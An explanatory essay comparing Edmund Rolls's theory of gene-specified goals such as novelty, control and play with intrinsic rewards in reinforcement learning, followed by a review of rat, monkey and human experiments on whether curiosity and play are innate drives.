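# Innate curiosity and novelty drives compared with intrinsic rewards in reinforcement learning

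## What are gene-specified goals, and what are intrinsic rewards?

Animals and people explore unfamiliar places, play, and work at puzzles when nobody feeds or pays them for it. Psychologists call this intrinsic motivation, which means doing something because it is interesting or enjoyable in itself. Computer scientists have borrowed the term for a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. An intrinsic reward is one the program computes from its own experience, such as a bonus for reaching a situation that is new to it.

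Suppose a child leaves a half-eaten lunch to work at the catch of a wooden box. Under certain conditions, hungry rats also explore unfamiliar spaces rather than eat, as Barto (2012) recounts in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*. Now suppose a program is playing a video game with many rooms and very few points to win, and its designer has added a small bonus for each new screen. The program keeps moving from room to room although its score stays at zero. The child and the program behave similarly, but a designer wrote the program's bonus, while on one theory of emotion the child's interest goes back to genes that make novelty rewarding.

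### Rolls's theory of emotion

That theory comes from the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls, who in *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala* (2023) defines an emotion as a state that a reward or punisher produces when it arrives, stops or fails to arrive. A reward is anything an animal will work for, and a punisher is anything it will escape or avoid. For example, praise or a pleasant touch produces happiness, and a fast-approaching bus produces fear. Losing a reward produces anger if the animal can do something about it and sadness if it can't, and the end of a pain produces relief. The scheme applies to each reward separately, which is why missing out on an ice cream feels different from missing out on a caress. It predicts that the child will feel pleasure when the box opens and frustration when the catch jams.

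Many responses to a stimulus fall outside this definition. Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, asks whether the animal can learn an arbitrary action to get what it is after. A rat that can learn either to raise or to lower its tail for a piece of food has the food as a goal, whereas a plant bending toward light cannot learn an arbitrary action to get it. Another test is to reduce the food's value by feeding an animal until it has had enough, then offering the same food again. If the animal makes no effort on the first offer, the value of the food was controlling its behaviour. If it responds anyway, the behaviour has become a habit, and Rolls holds that habits involve little emotion.

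On this account, motivation and emotion are two phases of one process. Motivation is the state of working for a reward that has not yet come, and emotion is the state that follows when the reward comes or fails to come. In Rolls's example, an animal has an even chance of getting a sip of fruit juice worth 1, so the expected value while it waits is 0.5. Afterwards, its emotional state is 1 if the juice came and 0 if it did not.

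Gene-specified goals are Rolls's term for stimuli that genes make rewarding or punishing, leaving the animal to learn how to obtain or avoid them. A genome could in principle fix a response to every important stimulus, and something like this happens for a few stimuli, as when chickens peck at grain. But *Emotion and decision-making explained* (Rolls, 2014) argued that each such pairing takes up genetic information and adds a chance of error. Fixed responses are also of little use when the environment changes. Making certain stimuli rewarding or punishing requires less genetic information and leaves the actions to learning. An animal whose genes make sweetness rewarding can learn to climb for fruit, and a person can learn to buy it in a shop.

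A primary reinforcer is a reward or punisher that works without learning. An animal finds its first sweet taste rewarding and tries to escape its first pain. A secondary reinforcer becomes rewarding or punishing by association, as when the sight of a food comes to attract an animal because the taste has regularly followed it. Rolls estimates that there may be "in the order of 100" primary reinforcers, each specified by different genes and each producing its own kind of feeling. The figure is a rough guess, and nobody has counted the genes.

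### Novelty, control, play, problems and danger

Rolls lists examples of primary reinforcers in a long table. Most are unsurprising, such as salt for a salt-deficient animal, pain, warmth, courtship and an infant's crying. A group near the end, headed "Other", includes sleep, reputation and breathing. Five entries in this group concern exploration and play.

| Entry in Rolls's table | How Rolls classes it | Adaptive reason he gives |
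|---|---|---|
| Novel stimuli | Reward | Encourages animals to investigate the full range of conditions in which their genes operate |
| Control over actions | Reward | None |
| Play | Reward | None |
| Solving an intellectual problem | Reward | Practice at it might be adaptive |
| Danger, stimulation, excitement | Reward if not too extreme | Practice, with a question mark |

Rolls gives his fullest argument for novelty. He reasons that an animal that never sought out anything new would stay in familiar surroundings, and its genes would never be exposed to conditions in which they might do better than their rivals. Attraction to novelty and sensory-specific satiety, the fall in a reward's value after a few minutes of it, together lead an animal to sample many kinds of reward. Rolls limits the claim to stimuli that are "somewhat" novel. He adds that the orbitofrontal cortex, the region where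 the primate brain first represents reward value, contains neurons that respond to novel stimuli. This fits the theory, although such neurons could also respond to novelty in an animal that had learned to value it.

The other reasons are weaker. Practice is a plausible benefit of puzzles and of mild danger, but Rolls uses "might" for puzzles and a question mark for danger. For control and play, he writes only "Reward".

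The table is therefore a set of proposals and does not prove that any of these goals is innate. Rolls describes it as a list of what may be primary reinforcers in at least some species, and he accepts that some entries may turn out to be secondary. His discussion of diet shows how a learned preference can look innate. An animal that lacks a vitamin comes to prefer foods that contain it, but it may not choose such a food on first tasting it. It eats some, its condition improves later, and it associates the improvement with the taste. A taste for puzzles could in principle arise in a similar way, from years of praise for solving them, and only experiments with animals and infants can show whether it is innate or learned.

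### Reinforcement learning from the beginning

At each step, a reinforcement learning program, or agent, receives a description of its situation, called the state, and chooses an action. It then receives a number, the reward, and enters a new state. In the video game, the state might be the picture on the screen, the action a movement of the joystick, and the reward the points just scored. The agent chooses actions using a rule called its policy, which links states to actions, and it learns by changing this policy to get more reward over time.

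What the agent tries to make as large as possible is a sum of future rewards, the return:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps later than another of the same size counts for about a third as much, because 0.9¹⁰ is roughly 0.35.

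The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state onward. A state can have a high value even if it yields no reward itself. For example, a doorway may yield no points but have a high value because it leads to rooms that do. Barto, one of the founders of the field, gives the example of an early backgammon move that sets up an advance much later in the game. A program that has learned good estimates of value can in effect reward that move at once. He likens this to secondary reinforcement in animals, where the win corresponds to a primary reward and the promising position has become rewarding because it predicts the win.

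All this works badly when rewards are rare. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, mention a maze that gives a reward only at the exit and a robot arm that must complete a long series of movements before it gets any reward at all. An agent that begins with random actions may never reach the reward, and until it does, it has no way to tell a good action from a bad one. The usual remedy is to add a second reward:

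r = rᵉ + βrⁱ

The first term, rᵉ, is the extrinsic reward, which comes from the task the designer wants done. The second, rⁱ, is the intrinsic reward. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (2017), a survey, describes intrinsic reward as derived from the agent's own history and its current model of the world, and independent of external resources. The weight β (beta) sets how much the intrinsic reward counts.

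Changing β can change which policy is best. Suppose the exit of a maze is worth 1 point and each new screen brings an intrinsic reward of 1. The agent has time either to reach the exit, passing five new screens on the way, or to tour twelve new screens elsewhere. Ignoring discounting, with β at 0.1 the exit route earns 1.5 and the tour earns 1.2, so the better policy is to leave the maze. With β at 1, the exit route earns 6 and the tour earns 12, so the better policy is to stay in the maze.

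Designers usually fix β by hand, according to *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), even though the right balance may differ between tasks and between stages of training. Some reduce β as training goes on. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a good reason to do so: the bonus changes the problem the agent is solving, and if it persists, it can leave the agent with a policy that is no longer the best for the original task.

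The learning procedure receives a single number and adjusts the policy in the same way whichever kind of reward the number came from. Rolls's account of animals is different. He argues that evolution has set the strengths of different rewards on a common scale, so that food, water and novelty can compete and each wins some of the time, but that the brain does not convert them into a common currency. If it did, the systems that select actions would lack the information needed to choose which reward to pursue. The equation above does make that conversion by adding points and novelty together, so the total does not show how much came from each.

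### Reward, fitness and the word "intrinsic"

Both kinds of reward differ from success. For animals, the measure of success is fitness, which for Rolls means passing on genes to the next generation. An animal cannot taste or see fitness, but it can taste sweetness, which has been a good sign of energy in food for long enough that genes making it rewarding have spread. An artificial sweetener still tastes good but supplies almost no energy. Similarly, the program touring its twelve screens gets plenty of reward but makes no progress through the maze.

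Barto draws an analogy between secondary and primary rewards. Something becomes a secondary reward when an animal learns during its life that it predicts primary reward. Similarly, natural selection makes something a primary reward because it has predicted reproductive success over many generations.

The same reasoning makes "intrinsic" hard to define. Barto argues that extrinsic and intrinsic rewards can't be distinguished by whether they come from outside or inside the animal, because every reward signal arises inside it. Chocolate is an object in the world, but the signal that makes an animal come back for more is activity in its brain and depends on internal conditions such as hunger. Curiosity, conversely, often needs an outside object to set it off. Barto concludes that rewards lie on a continuum, from those such as food, which have a short and direct link to survival and reproduction,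 to those of exploration and play, whose benefits are real but distant and uncertain.

Rolls's table does not make this division, and lists sweet tastes and novel stimuli together. The division is easier to make in machine learning, because a designer has a task in mind. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, defines extrinsic reward by its direct relation to the desired task and intrinsic reward by its relative independence of any particular task. A child has no designer and no assigned task, so "extrinsic" cannot mean quite the same thing for a child as for a program. For the child, food is the nearest equivalent to the game's points.

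### Two kinds of uncertainty

Many intrinsic rewards depend on the agent's uncertainty, which can be epistemic or aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge and can be removed with more data, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance and cannot. For example, after one toss of a bent coin, nobody can say how strongly it favours heads. After a thousand tosses the estimate is good, so the epistemic uncertainty has nearly gone, but the result of the next toss is still uncertain because it depends on chance.

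The child's uncertainty about what is in the box is epistemic, so opening the lid resolves it. Hou and colleagues apply the distinction to learning agents. They treat each new observation as the sum of a part that follows from the state and the action, which a model can learn to predict, and a random part that is independent of both. If the random part is large, an agent rewarded for its prediction errors will keep receiving reward for as long as it watches, even as it gets to know its surroundings. This causes the noisy-TV problem, in which some curious agents tend to stay with a source of endless random change, such as a screen of static.

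### A provisional pairing

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Hybrid Intrinsic Reward Model* (2025) sorts intrinsic rewards into three broad families: count-based exploration, which favours states the agent has seldom visited; curiosity-driven exploration, which often relies on prediction errors; and skill discovery, in which the agent learns a set of distinct behaviours. Several intrinsic rewards resemble goals in Rolls's table closely enough to compare. The pairing below is provisional and is not Rolls's own.

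| Goal in Rolls's table | Nearest machine reward | What earns the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Novel stimuli | Novelty bonus | Reaching a state the agent has rarely or never met |
| Control over actions | Empowerment | Being where the agent's actions do most to determine what it will observe next |
| Solving an intellectual problem | Learning progress | Improvement in the agent's predictions or skills |

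Novelty is the gene-specified goal that most closely matches an intrinsic reward, but the match is imperfect. A typical novelty bonus is largest for the least familiar state, whereas Rolls expects animals to favour things that are only somewhat new. The bonus also helps one agent find the reward in one task, while Rolls argues that genes benefit over generations when the animals that carry them explore new surroundings.

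How well Rolls's entry "control over actions" matches empowerment depends on how one reads it. The入 entry could mean command of one's own movements, while empowerment is the broader power to affect what happens next. In 1959 Robert White proposed that animals and people have a general urge toward competence, by which he meant effective interaction with the environment. This idea is closer to empowerment, and Barto credits White with a strong influence on his own group's work on intrinsic reward. If Rolls's entry means something like White's competence, the match with empowerment is fair.

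Practice links Rolls's entry on solving intellectual problems to learning-progress rewards. Rolls himself suggests practice as the reason for the entry, and practice brings the improvement that a learning-progress reward measures. Hou and colleagues took the idea for their version of this reward from evidence that people track their own progress as they explore. Rolls's entry is about solving the problem, which comes at the end, while a learning-progress reward accumulates along the way and drops to zero once no further improvement is possible.

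Some items on each side have no counterpart on the other. Moderate danger doesn't clearly fit any of the three families of machine reward, and play is too varied to match any single bonus. Rolls's table has no entry for surprise, which many curiosity bonuses are based on, or for information gain, which is how much an observation changes an agent's beliefs about the world.

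## Is curiosity an innate goal or a learned habit?

Most of the experimental evidence is against the view that all curiosity is learned from past rewards. Many psychologists held this view in the first half of the twentieth century. They thought that animals and people learn to like exploring because it has led to food, safety or relief from some other bodily need. For example, a child who has often found sweets in boxes may come to enjoy opening boxes for that reason alone. If they were right, novelty would be a secondary reinforcer and would not belong in Rolls's table. The evidence that curiosity does not depend on past rewards is much stronger than the evidence that particular genes make novelty a goal.

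### Hull's drive theory

The most influential version of the learned view came from the psychologist Clark Hull. As *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) summarizes his theory, a bodily deficit such as a lack of food or water creates a primary drive, which makes the animal active. Anything that reduces the drive works as a reward. The animal learns to like other things because they are repeatedly paired with the reduction of a primary drive. For example, a hungry rat that finds food at the end of one unfamiliar tunnel after another would come to like unfamiliar tunnels.

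The theory is simple, since it needs only a short list of innate rewards, and exploring does often lead animals to food. It also makes testable predictions. Animals should show little curiosity until they have had many chances to learn that exploring leads to rewards. A well-fed animal should have little reason to explore, and curiosity should fade in an animal that keeps exploring without finding anything it needs.

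Hull's critics agreed that exploration helps animals survive. They argued that evolution had already made exploration rewarding, so an individual animal did not have to learn to value it by being rewarded with food.

### Animals that work to explore

One early experiment measured how much pain a rat would accept to explore. Henry Nissen ran it in C. J. Warden's laboratory at Columbia University, and Warden (1931) reprinted the report in *Animal Motivation*. An electrified grid separated a starting box from a maze containing wood shavings, blocks, corks and a rubber mat. Nissen used 20 adult male rats that had plenty of food and water in their cages. Each rat made five practice crossings but entered the maze on only two of them, for ten seconds each time, so that it would know what lay beyond the grid without getting used to it. In the 20-minute test that followed, Nissen let the rat explore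 for eight to ten seconds after each crossing and then returned it to the start.

The rats crossed to the maze 6.0 times on average. Nissen compared them with three other groups of males. Rats that were not hungry crossed to food about 2.7 times, rats that were not thirsty crossed to water about 3.7 times, and sexually active males crossed to a small empty box about 3 times. The maze roughly doubled the number of crossings, but individual rats varied so much that Nissen called the result "not entirely reliable statistically". The maze was also much larger than the boxes in the other tests, so some rats may have crossed for the space to run. Nissen thought this unlikely because their home cages had plenty of room for exercise.

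Warden's laboratory used the same grid to compare exploration with other drives:

| What lay beyond the grid | Number of rats | Average crossings in 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| The mother's own litter | 10 | 22.4 |
| Water, after one day without it | 20 | 20.4 |
| Food, after three days without it | 20 | 18.2 |
| A rat of the opposite sex | 41 | 13.8 |
| An unfamiliar maze | 20 | 6.0 |

Exploration came last by a wide margin. The comparison is a little unfair, because the laboratory varied hunger, thirst and sexual deprivation to find when each drive was strongest but tested exploration under only one condition. Nissen suspected that his rats would have crossed more often if he had first confined them in a small closed box with little to see or hear.

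He also considered whether the behaviour was learned. Hunger might make a young animal move about at random, the movement might sometimes lead it to food, and novelty might become attractive by association. But his own rats had had little opportunity to learn this way, because they had lived in uniform cages where exploring brought no particular reward.

Two decades later, Harry Harlow gave rhesus monkeys mechanical puzzles, such as a hinged hasp held shut by a hook and a pin. The monkeys worked at complicated puzzles for hours, although solving them brought no food or other reward. Harlow proposed that monkeys have a "manipulation drive", and his 1950 report was the first to use the term "intrinsic motivation", according to *Intrinsic motivations and open-ended development in animals, humans, and robots* (Baldassarre, Stafford and colleagues, 2014). The experiment shows that monkeys will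 work at a puzzle without a reward, but it is weaker evidence that the motivation is innate, because the monkeys may have learned earlier in life that handling objects sometimes produces food.

In 1953 Robert Butler showed that monkeys would learn a task when the only reward was a look through a window at other monkeys. This result alone does not prove curiosity, because company may be rewarding in itself. In 1954 Butler and Harlow offered monkeys other views. Macmillan's *Brain Maintenance*, a textbook page on the experiment, describes a toy train as a strong incentive for a monkey looking out from its dimly lit quarters and a bowl of fruit as less rewarding. If monkeys had learned to like looking because they associated it with food, we would expect the fruit to be at least as rewarding as the train.

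Experiments with rodents gave similar results. Baldassarre and colleagues mention mice that learned actions whose only effect was a click or a movement of the cage platform. In 1954 Myers and Miller looked for a learned drive based on hunger in rats. They did not find one, and instead reported evidence that exploration had motivated the rats' learning.

Singh and colleagues point out that children explore very soon after birth, before they could have experienced the many pairings with food or comfort that Hull's theory requires. This timing is a good argument against the theory, but much of a young baby's exploration is looking, and babies do not always look longest at what is new. They often prefer a familiar sight at first and shift to new ones later, a pattern that Baldassarre and colleagues include among the challenges for theories of intrinsic motivation.

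### The extinction argument

Another argument against Hull is that exploration stays rewarding even when it brings no other reward. Suppose an experimenter sounds a click each time a rat gets food, until the rat will press a lever just to hear the click. If the food stops coming, the click gradually loses its value, which psychologists call extinction, and the rat stops pressing. A secondary reinforcer such as the click extinguishes unless it is often paired with the primary reinforcer it predicts, in this case food. If exploration were rewarding only because it had led to food, it too should extinguish when the food stops. Singh and colleagues report that the opportunity to explore keeps its energizing effect without any such pairing.

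Daniel Berlyne, a psychologist who spent much of his career studying curiosity, also came to think it unlikely that exploration derived from hunger, thirst, sex, pain or fear. He grew more doubtful as experimenters learned more about what sets off exploration and how early it appears.

Animals lose interest in a new object as they encounter it repeatedly, which is called habituation. This can look like extinction, but the two differ in how the animal should respond to the next new object. An animal that has only habituated to a toy train should still be interested in a toy boat. If it had learned to like novelty in general because novelty led to food, its interest should weaken over a long series of new toys without food.

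Occasional rewards also complicate the argument, because they can sustain a learned preference for a long time, and animals outside the laboratory do sometimes find rewards by exploring. The best evidence therefore comes from animals for which exploring has never led to food. Nissen's cage-reared rats nearly meet this condition, but he tested them for only 20 minutes, which is too short to show that their interest would have lasted.

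### Orienting to something new and working to get it

When an animal hears a sudden noise, it turns its head, its pupils widen and its heart rate changes. Modirshanechi, Kondrakiewicz and colleagues (2023), in *Curiosity-driven exploration*, call this reactive orienting and regard it as the most basic form of curiosity. It occurs across the animal kingdom and begins very quickly. The response is much the same across the senses. Mice, for example, start sniffing in response to new sounds and lights as well as new smells. The response habituates after a few exposures. *To know or not to know* (2024), a review of research on animal curiosity, attributes this to a simple form of learning that involves no association between events.

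Orienting is almost certainly innate, but it does not make novelty a goal by Rolls's test, because turning toward a noise is a fixed, unlearned response. Butler's monkeys had to learn what to do to see through the window, so the view was a goal. *Seeking motivation and reward* (2022), a review of the brain systems involved, uses a similar standard and counts a new stimulus as a reward if it both prompts and reinforces approach.

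In 1960 Berlyne divided exploration into three kinds: orienting the sense organs, moving through the environment, and investigating (acting on objects to change them). The division matters because looking at something does not always lead to acting on it. *Intrinsic recreation of moderately uncertain events in macaques* (Iki, Iwaoki et al., 2026) cites studies in which children and several species of monkey looked longer at an unexpected event but then failed to search in the right place. Many experiments on infant curiosity measure only looking time, so they cannot show that novelty is a goal.

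Iki and colleagues gave Japanese macaques a touchscreen game with no food reward. When a monkey pressed one of two coloured buttons, a puppet popped up from behind a hedge. In the first experiment, one button made the puppet appear in nearly the same place each time, while the other varied its position moderately. In the second, one button varied the position moderately and the other made it random. Because monkeys often favour a particular colour or side, the experimenters also ran sessions in which the buttons produced sounds but no puppet.

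The monkeys' choices shifted toward moderate variation in both experiments. The estimated chance of choosing the moderate button rose from 47.5% without the puppet to 57.1% with it in the first experiment, and from 46.4% to 59.9% in the second. When the puppet appeared in the first experiment, the monkeys also took less than half as long to repeat the moderate button as to repeat the predictable one. These effects are modest, and only eight monkeys in the first experiment and five in the second played enough to count. Responses in the first experiment also slowed over trials and sessions, which is consistent with the monkeys habituating to the game.

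This result meets Rolls's test better than looking times do, because pressing a coloured button is an arbitrary action. It also loosely fits his claim that animals like what is "somewhat" novel, but the monkeys were choosing how unpredictable the puppet would be, and the puppet itself soon became familiar. The monkeys were adults, so the experiment cannot show whether they were born with the preference.

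### Curiosity, interest and missing information

Berlyne also distinguished two kinds of curiosity by what satisfies them. Perceptual curiosity is an attraction to new sights, sounds and smells, and it occurs in all animals. Epistemic curiosity is the desire for knowledge, and he thought only humans have it. A child may pick up a rattling wooden box out of perceptual curiosity, then wonder how its catch works out of epistemic curiosity. Modirshanechi and colleagues consider the boundary blurry, because an animal that inspects a new object may form a lasting memory of it, which is arguably a kind of knowledge.

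The economist George Loewenstein proposed in 1994 that curiosity comes from an information gap, the difference between what people know and what they want to know. This explains why a half-finished story can be harder to put down than one not yet begun. There is no gap to close once a person knows the answer, and a person who knows nothing about a subject may not notice that anything is missing.

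Experiments with trivia questions support this idea. In *Motivated Cognition*, Gottlieb, Lopes and Oudeyer (2017) describe a 2009 study by Kang and colleagues in which people read questions, rated their curiosity and their confidence that they knew the answer, and then waited to see the answer. People were most curious when they were moderately confident, and they were willing to pay more for answers they were more curious about.

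A simple formula gives the same pattern. If p is the chance that a person's guess is right, the uncertainty about whether it is right can be measured as p(1 − p). This is highest, at 0.25, when the guess is equally likely to be right or wrong (p = 0.5), and it falls to 0.09 when p is 0.1 or 0.9. If curiosity depended only on unfamiliarity, it should have been strongest for the questions people knew least about.

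The information-gap theory describes what triggers curiosity, but does not settle whether curiosity is innate. A chess player may want to know how a famous game ended, while someone who has never played may not care. The player has learned to care about chess, but the desire to fill in missing facts may still be innate.

Interest is a broader state than curiosity about a particular question. The child may be curious about what is in the box until the lid opens, and then stay interested in the catch for another half hour. In Rolls's terms, curiosity fits the motivational phase, and the pleasure of finding out is the emotion that follows. Interest seems to cover both, because each small discovery is rewarding and leads to another question. People can describe these states, but experimenters can only infer them in other animals from behavior.

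### Monkeys that choose information they cannot use

People often want to know what is coming even when they can do nothing about it. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009) tested two rhesus monkeys for the same preference in *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*. On each trial, a monkey chose between two coloured targets by looking at one. One colour brought up a symbol that showed whether a large or small drink of water was coming, and the other brought up a symbol with no meaning. The drink arrived a few seconds after the choice, and the two sizes were equally likely whichever colour the monkey had chosen. One monkey chose the informative colour about 80% of the time, and the other chose it almost every time.

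The monkeys might have used the warning to get more pleasure from the water, for example by tensing their cheeks in advance. The experimenters therefore ran a second version in which an informative symbol always appeared well before the drink, and the monkey chose only whether to see one immediately or later. Both monkeys preferred to see it immediately. When the experimenters swapped the meanings of the colours, both changed their choices to match. This is good evidence that the monkeys wanted the information and looked at a certain colour only to get it.

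This result is not good evidence that the goal was innate. The symbols in this experiment always came before water, so they could have become secondary reinforcers, and the extinction argument does not apply because the water never stopped. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka themselves describe how this could produce the preference. Suppose the symbol for a large drink is worth 1 to the monkey and the symbol for a small drink is worth 0. The meaningless symbol is followed by either drink with equal probability, but it might be worth only 0.4 if the monkey gives extra weight to symbols that strongly predict reward. The informative colour leads to symbols worth 0.5 on average, so the monkey would prefer it even without caring about information.

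Another explanation is that looking forward to a reward is pleasant. *The value of what's to come* (2020), a human brain-imaging study, used this pleasure to explain why people like advance information. Someone who hears early that a prize is coming can enjoy the wait. Gottlieb and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment by Blanchard and colleagues in which monkeys gave up a little juice to see informative symbols. This shows how much the monkeys valued the information, but it doesn't rule out any of these explanations.

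### What the brain studies show

While the monkeys chose, Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka recorded from 47 probable dopamine neurons, which are important for learning from reward. These neurons fired more when a symbol promised a large drink and less when it promised a small one. The same neurons fired more when only the informative target was available and less when only the uninformative one was. This last difference was larger in the monkey with the stronger preference for information. In the other monkey, it was larger on days when the animal chose information more often.

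Neurons in the lateral habenula, one of the main inputs to dopamine neurons, carry a related signal. Modirshanechi and colleagues call it an "information prediction error", by analogy with the difference between the reward an animal expects and the reward it gets.

These recordings show that brain activity correlated with choice. The experimenters did not change the neurons' activity, so the results cannot show that it caused the monkeys to want information. They also cannot show whether the goal is innate or learned, because dopamine neurons respond to learned signals of food and water too. But the brain does not treat information exactly like other rewards. Modirshanechi and colleagues note that only some dopamine neurons respond to novelty, and that one group of neurons in the striatum, a region involved in choosing actions, anticipates information almost regardless of the size of the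 coming reward. This fits Rolls's view that the brain keeps different goals distinct.

Experiments on the zona incerta, a small region beneath the thalamus, provide causal evidence. In a 2022 study by Ogasawara and colleagues, monkeys looked at familiar pictures to bring up new ones. Many neurons in the zona incerta became active before these eye movements when a new picture was due, and the monkeys sought novelty less when the experimenters temporarily inactivated the region. The lateral habenula and many dopamine neurons did not appear to control this behaviour. In 2021 Ahmadlou and colleagues found that inhibitory neurons in the zona incerta of mice were essential for the decision to investigate an object or another mouse.

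According to *Neurocircuitry of Predatory Hunting*, a review, activating inhibitory neurons in the region with light made animals poke their noses into things more often and prefer the side where they received the stimulation. This suggests that the neurons' activity is itself rewarding. But stimulating these neurons can cause binge eating, and ghrelin, a hunger signal from the gut, activates them.

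The zona incerta is therefore probably not a centre for novelty alone. *Zona incerta distributes a broad movement signal that modulates behavior* (2023) gives another reason for doubt. It reports that damaging or manipulating the region's inhibitory neurons in mice changed how the animals moved but had little effect on how well they performed, so inactivating the region may reduce novelty seeking partly by changing how an animal moves as it explores. Even if the effect is entirely on motivation, it shows how the adult brain produces novelty seeking and leaves open how the brain came to work that way.

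### Fear, individual differences and genes

Animals also avoid new things, which may be dangerous. Modirshanechi and colleagues report that the response to novelty varies considerably between individuals and between experiments. They also describe dopamine release in one part of the striatum that accompanies avoidance of a new object, possibly because it reflects how threatening the animal judges the object to be. Nissen had already limited his account to new situations that do not frighten the animal. Fear of novelty is compatible with an innate attraction to it, and the balance between them can depend on how strange the object is. A rat that stays in its corner may therefore be curious as well as afraid.

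Individual differences can be large even when nothing is obviously frightening. In Nissen's experiment, the number of crossings averaged 6.0, with a standard deviation of 4.9. Novelty seeking also falls with age, which *Reduction in the activity of VTA/SNc dopaminergic neurons underlies aging-related decline* (2023) attributes to lower activity in midbrain dopamine neurons.

Some researchers have looked for genes behind these differences. The best-known candidate is DRD4, which codes for a dopamine receptor. In 1996 two research groups linked a longer version of this gene to higher scores on novelty-seeking questionnaires, but later studies gave conflicting results. Even a firm link would have helped explain only why some people seek more novelty than others, not why people seek novelty at all, which may depend on genes that everyone shares.

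Disabling a gene is a more direct test, though the results so far are no clearer. *Histamine and motivation*, a review, describes mice that lack an enzyme needed to make histamine, a chemical that helps keep the brain alert. In one study these mice explored an open space less than normal mice did, but another study found no difference in how much they moved around. The mice were also less aroused in new surroundings, so they may have explored less because they were less alert rather than less interested in novelty.

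A preference can also be unlearned without having its own genes. Nissen suggested that the sense organs might need stimulation just as muscles need exercise. If so, animals would seek out new sights and sounds from birth, but as a by-product of how nervous tissue generally works. Rolls makes the stronger claim that genes specify novelty as a reward. Sweetness is an easier case, because known genes code for a sweet receptor on the tongue. Novelty cannot have such a receptor, because whether something is new depends on what the animal has met before. Any genes for novelty seeking would have to act on the connections between memory and reward.

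A test would be convincing if researchers changed a few such genes and the animal stopped working to see new things, but still worked as hard for food and was just as active and alert. Neither the histamine experiments nor the work on DRD4 meets this standard.

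## Is play a separate drive from curiosity?

Rolls's table lists play and novel stimuli as separate rewards, but the two are easy to confuse. A child who fiddles with the catch of a box may be finding out how it works. If the child then keeps opening the box with only the left hand, there is little more to find out, and most people would call it play. The best evidence that play has its own motive comes from young rats, which will press a lever for a minute of wrestling. The evidence for solitary play, like the child's, is weaker.

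### What counts as play

Observers used to identify play by whether an animal seemed to be having fun. In 2005 Gordon Burghardt, who studies animal behaviour, proposed five criteria that do not depend on guessing at feelings. Pellis, Pellis and Himmler (2014), in *How Play Makes for a More Adaptable Brain*, summarize them. Play is behaviour that:

- is not fully useful in the situation where it occurs
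- is voluntary
- differs in some way from the serious version of the same behaviour
- recurs, but not in exactly the same form each time
- appears in healthy animals that are not under stress

*Playing it cool*, a study of young Tibetan macaques, gives the second criterion for play as "voluntary, rewarding, or autotelic" (pursued for its own sake). This makes reward part of the definition, so experiments still have to show that animals find play rewarding.

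Some turtles, wasps and octopuses meet the criteria for play, as well as dogs and monkeys. But play occurs in only five of about thirty animal phyla, the major groups that differ in basic body plan. *The drivers and functions of rock juggling in otters* points out that play uses energy and risks injury. Among wild chimpanzees in West Africa, play fighting spreads infections that in some years kill many of the young. Natural selection should remove a harmful habit that brings no benefit, and the family tree of mice, rats and hamsters suggests that several species have lost play fighting. Where play persists, it either benefits the animal or does it very little harm.

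### Working for the chance to play

In 1963 Mason, Saxon and Sharpe gave chimpanzees two levers. One brought food, and the other brought a person who either petted the animal or played with it by tickling, pulling and pushing. Vanderschuren (2010), in *How the Brain Makes Play Fun*, reports that the chimpanzees chose play over fruit 40% of the time when hungry and almost 70% of the time after a meal. In a second experiment, well-fed chimpanzees chose play over fruit half the time and over ordinary chow 80% of the time. The chimpanzees chose play more often than petting, so company alone does not explain the result.

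Young rats also distinguish play from company. In 1981 Humphreys and Einon let them choose between a normal partner and one that a drug had made friendly but unwilling to play. The rats went to the normal partner 60 to 80% of the time.

Achterberg, van Swieten and colleagues, in *Opioid modulation of social play reward in juvenile rats*, measured how hard a rat would work to play with another rat. They kept young males alone five days a week, then put each one in a chamber with a partner behind a metal door. Pressing one lever opened the door for a minute, and pressing another did nothing. The number of presses required for each opening rose from 1 to 2, 4, 6, 9, 12, 15, 25 and so on, until the rat went ten minutes without earning another. To qualify for the drug tests that followed, a rat had to earn at least six openings a session, which took 34 presses.

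Naloxone, a drug that blocks the brain's opioid receptors, made the rats press less and play less. When both rats had received a moderate dose of morphine, which activates those receptors, they wrestled more but did not press more to get at each other. A drug can therefore increase play without increasing the effort an animal will make for it.

The same laboratory tested whether rats come to like a place where they have played. For eight days each rat spent half an hour with a partner in one compartment and half an hour alone in another that looked and felt different. The next day, with no partner in either compartment, the rats spent more time in the one where they had met the partner. Rats given naloxone during training did not develop this preference. In an earlier experiment that Vanderschuren describes, the preference extinguished over daily visits without a partner and returned after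 a single new session, so the compartment had become a secondary reinforcer.

A lever press is an arbitrary action, so play passes Rolls's test for a goal. Its strength as a goal depends on the animal and on what else is on offer. Most of these experiments used rats that lived alone, which makes any contact more valuable to them. *Characterization of nucleus accumbens dopamine dynamics during positive and negative operant reinforcement* reports that rats strongly preferred a tasty high-carbohydrate food to social interaction, although it measured contact with another rat, not play specifically.

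### Isolation and the missing cortex

Like hunger, the appetite for play grows with deprivation. In *Social deprivation and play in rats*, Panksepp and Beatty (1980) counted pins, in which one rat lies on its back with the other on top. Rats pinned each other much more often after time alone and less often after plenty of company. This doesn't show that play and curiosity are separate drives, because a solitary cage is dull as well as lonely, and Nissen expected confinement to make rats explore more too.

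Rats do not seem to learn the motive to play from playing. In *The effects of early social isolation on the motivation for social play*, Ikemoto and Panksepp (1992) raised some rats alone from 15 days of age, before play normally becomes frequent, and others with their families. From 24 days all the rats lived alone, and the researchers then watched pairs with the same upbringing. The rats isolated earlier did as much rough-and-tumble play as the others, and in a maze they chose company over food more often. They had spent two weeks with their mothers and littermates, so the experiment doesn't rule out all early learning, but it shows that the motive doesn't require a long history of rewarded play.

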